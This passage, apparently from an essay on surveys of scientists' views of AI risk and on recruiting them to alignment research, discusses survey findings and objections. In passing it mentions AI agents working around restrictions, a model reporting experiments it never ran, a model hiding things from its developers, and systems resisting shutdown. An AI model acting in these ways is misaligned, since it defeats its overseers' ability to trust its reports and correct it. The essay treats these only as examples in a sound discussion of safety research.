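None of these items is about loss of control or extinction. The closest is "change what it means to be human", which Bao left out when sorting respondents into groups because the answers did not fit neatly with either the risks or the benefits. It also received the lowest average rating of the five, 3.8 on a seven-point scale. Giving some people too much power received the highest, 5.2.

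The ambivalent share therefore can't show how many AI scientists accepted some risk of catastrophe, but it does show that enthusiasm about AI's benefits is a poor reason to assume that a scientist dismisses its risks. The ambivalent share was stable across analyses, at 41% in the dissertation and 40.9% in the later article, while the sceptical share fell from 21% to 9.5%. The scientists had answered only once, so the boundaries between the groups depend partly on the statistical model.

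One of Bao's other questions comes closer to catastrophe. Respondents rated their agreement that advancing AI quickly was more important than protecting society from its unknown risks. The average was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and even the group most supportive of AI disagreed slightly, averaging 2.7. "Unknown risks" could include loss of control, but also a new kind of discrimination.

In the AI Impacts survey, many of the specialists who worried about false information also gave an extremely bad outcome a sizeable chance, which is direct evidence that they put other harms ahead of catastrophe. Other priorities are therefore the best-supported explanation for many AI researchers' answers. Rejection of the risk explains part of the rest, and probably a large part among those who doubt that AGI will ever arrive. In Field's survey, 37% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their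 own, and 35% thought people could always turn them off. Unfamiliarity may add to both, but the evidence that it causes low concern is weak.

The balance among these explanations could be different for other scientists. In Bao's survey, life scientists rated both the risks and the benefits about 0.15 points lower on the seven-point scale than computer scientists did, with other characteristics held constant. They were also more likely to be fairly indifferent to both. Unfamiliarity would explain this indifference better than considered rejection or more urgent worries would. But the difference was small, and these life scientists had all published work related to AI, so colleagues who had never used it might think differently.

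### Inviting scientists into alignment work

An organisation that wants established scientists to work on alignment could waste a lot of effort by assuming they have never heard of the problem. Farrell and Shalizi would need a reply to their objections, and an introductory lecture would probably annoy them.

A useful reply depends on the objection. Someone who thinks AI will always be a passive tool might change their mind after seeing AI agents work around restrictions to complete a task. Someone who thinks AGI is too far away might look again at recent progress. But Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones, so a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't settle the question for them. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected, and plan to repeat such tests as models improve. Kapoor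 and colleagues would have a reason to reconsider if agents began to pass.

Sceptics can also do useful work without changing their minds. Testing whether AI can automate AI research would help both those who fear that prospect and those who doubt it. Defences against engineered viruses would help both groups too, and their value doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of superintelligence.

For scientists who haven't met the arguments, the choice of introduction matters. Field cites about 100 interviews that Vael Gates conducted with AI researchers in 2022. The researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical material by other machine-learning researchers. Field's respondents similarly found Russell's text the most convincing of the four. One respondent complained that a text extrapolated "naively from a graph", and said that anyone with a scientific brain would know better. Many scientists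 spend their careers looking for flaws in such extrapolations, so a forecast based on a rising line may be a poor introduction.

Scientists who put other harms first may already accept that catastrophe is possible, but they need a reason to spend time on alignment instead of the problem that worries them more. Some research would help with both. For example, better methods for finding out what happens inside a model would help a biologist who wants to know why it predicts that a compound is toxic, and an alignment researcher who wants to know whether it is hiding something from its developers.

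Unreliable results offer a similar starting point, since a model that reports an experiment it never ran is a problem for both chemists and alignment researchers. Methods for catching such reports could also help with more capable systems. This would fit what the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, calls the engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems that are already serious or that are minor but likely to grow. Steinhardt contrasts it with a philosophical approach, which considers the limits of very advanced systems and uses more thought experiments.

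The overlap has limits. Training a model on better data might stop it from inventing references without showing whether a more capable model would accept correction. A scientist could spend years making AI tools more accurate and mainly help companies build more powerful ones. Someone honestly inviting scientists to work on a shared problem would therefore explain which parts of it matter for control, and why.

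We don't know how many scientists would agree to work on alignment, and none of these surveys' published results include a question about it. The AI Impacts survey included a question about how valuable alignment work was compared with work on other problems in AI. Field's respondents mostly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. But researchers could approve of alignment research without intending to do any.

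Bao asked AI scientists how likely they were to use input from the social sciences in their own research. Their answers depended on what they thought of the social sciences and of collaboration between fields. When they estimated what most other AI scientists would do, their answers depended more on the risks and benefits they saw in AI. If alignment is similar, a physicist's decision to work on it may depend more on respect for the field than on how dangerous they think AI is, and good papers might recruit more physicists than frightening forecasts would. A survey could test this by asking scientists whether they would spend a month on a specific alignment project, and what would put them off.

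### Scientists' opinions as evidence about the risk

A virologist's opinion is strong evidence about whether an AI system's instructions for altering a virus would work, but much weaker evidence about whether a future system would resist being switched off. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says similarly that most AI researchers are experts in one branch of the field, and that a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in cybersecurity.

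The same caution applies to people who specialise in AI safety. In Field's survey they knew the safety concepts best but were less familiar with some machine-learning ones. Many people also choose that career because they are already worried, which partly explains why specialists agree with one another. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, has put it below 1%, so at least one of them must be badly wrong despite decades of experience with AI.

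O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociological research suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people slightly further away. AI researchers know how often their systems surprise them. If that is why their estimates vary so much, the variation is a reason for outsiders to avoid confidence in either direction.

Opinions about risk also reflect things other than evidence. Bao found that AI scientists with more conservative views saw lower risks, while those who followed political news closely saw higher ones. However, these and the other characteristics in the analysis accounted for only about 10% of the variation. The survey also asked about political subjects, such as inequality and threats to liberty, so politics might matter less for opinions about loss of control, which the survey could not measure.

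How much evidence scientists' silence about loss of control provides depends on the reason for it. If chemists don't mention loss of control because they have never read about it, their silence isn't evidence about the danger either way. If they accept some risk but consider other harms more pressing, their silence isn't evidence against the risk. If they have studied the arguments and found a mistake, that is evidence against the risk, though a single chemist who could explain the mistake would provide most of it.
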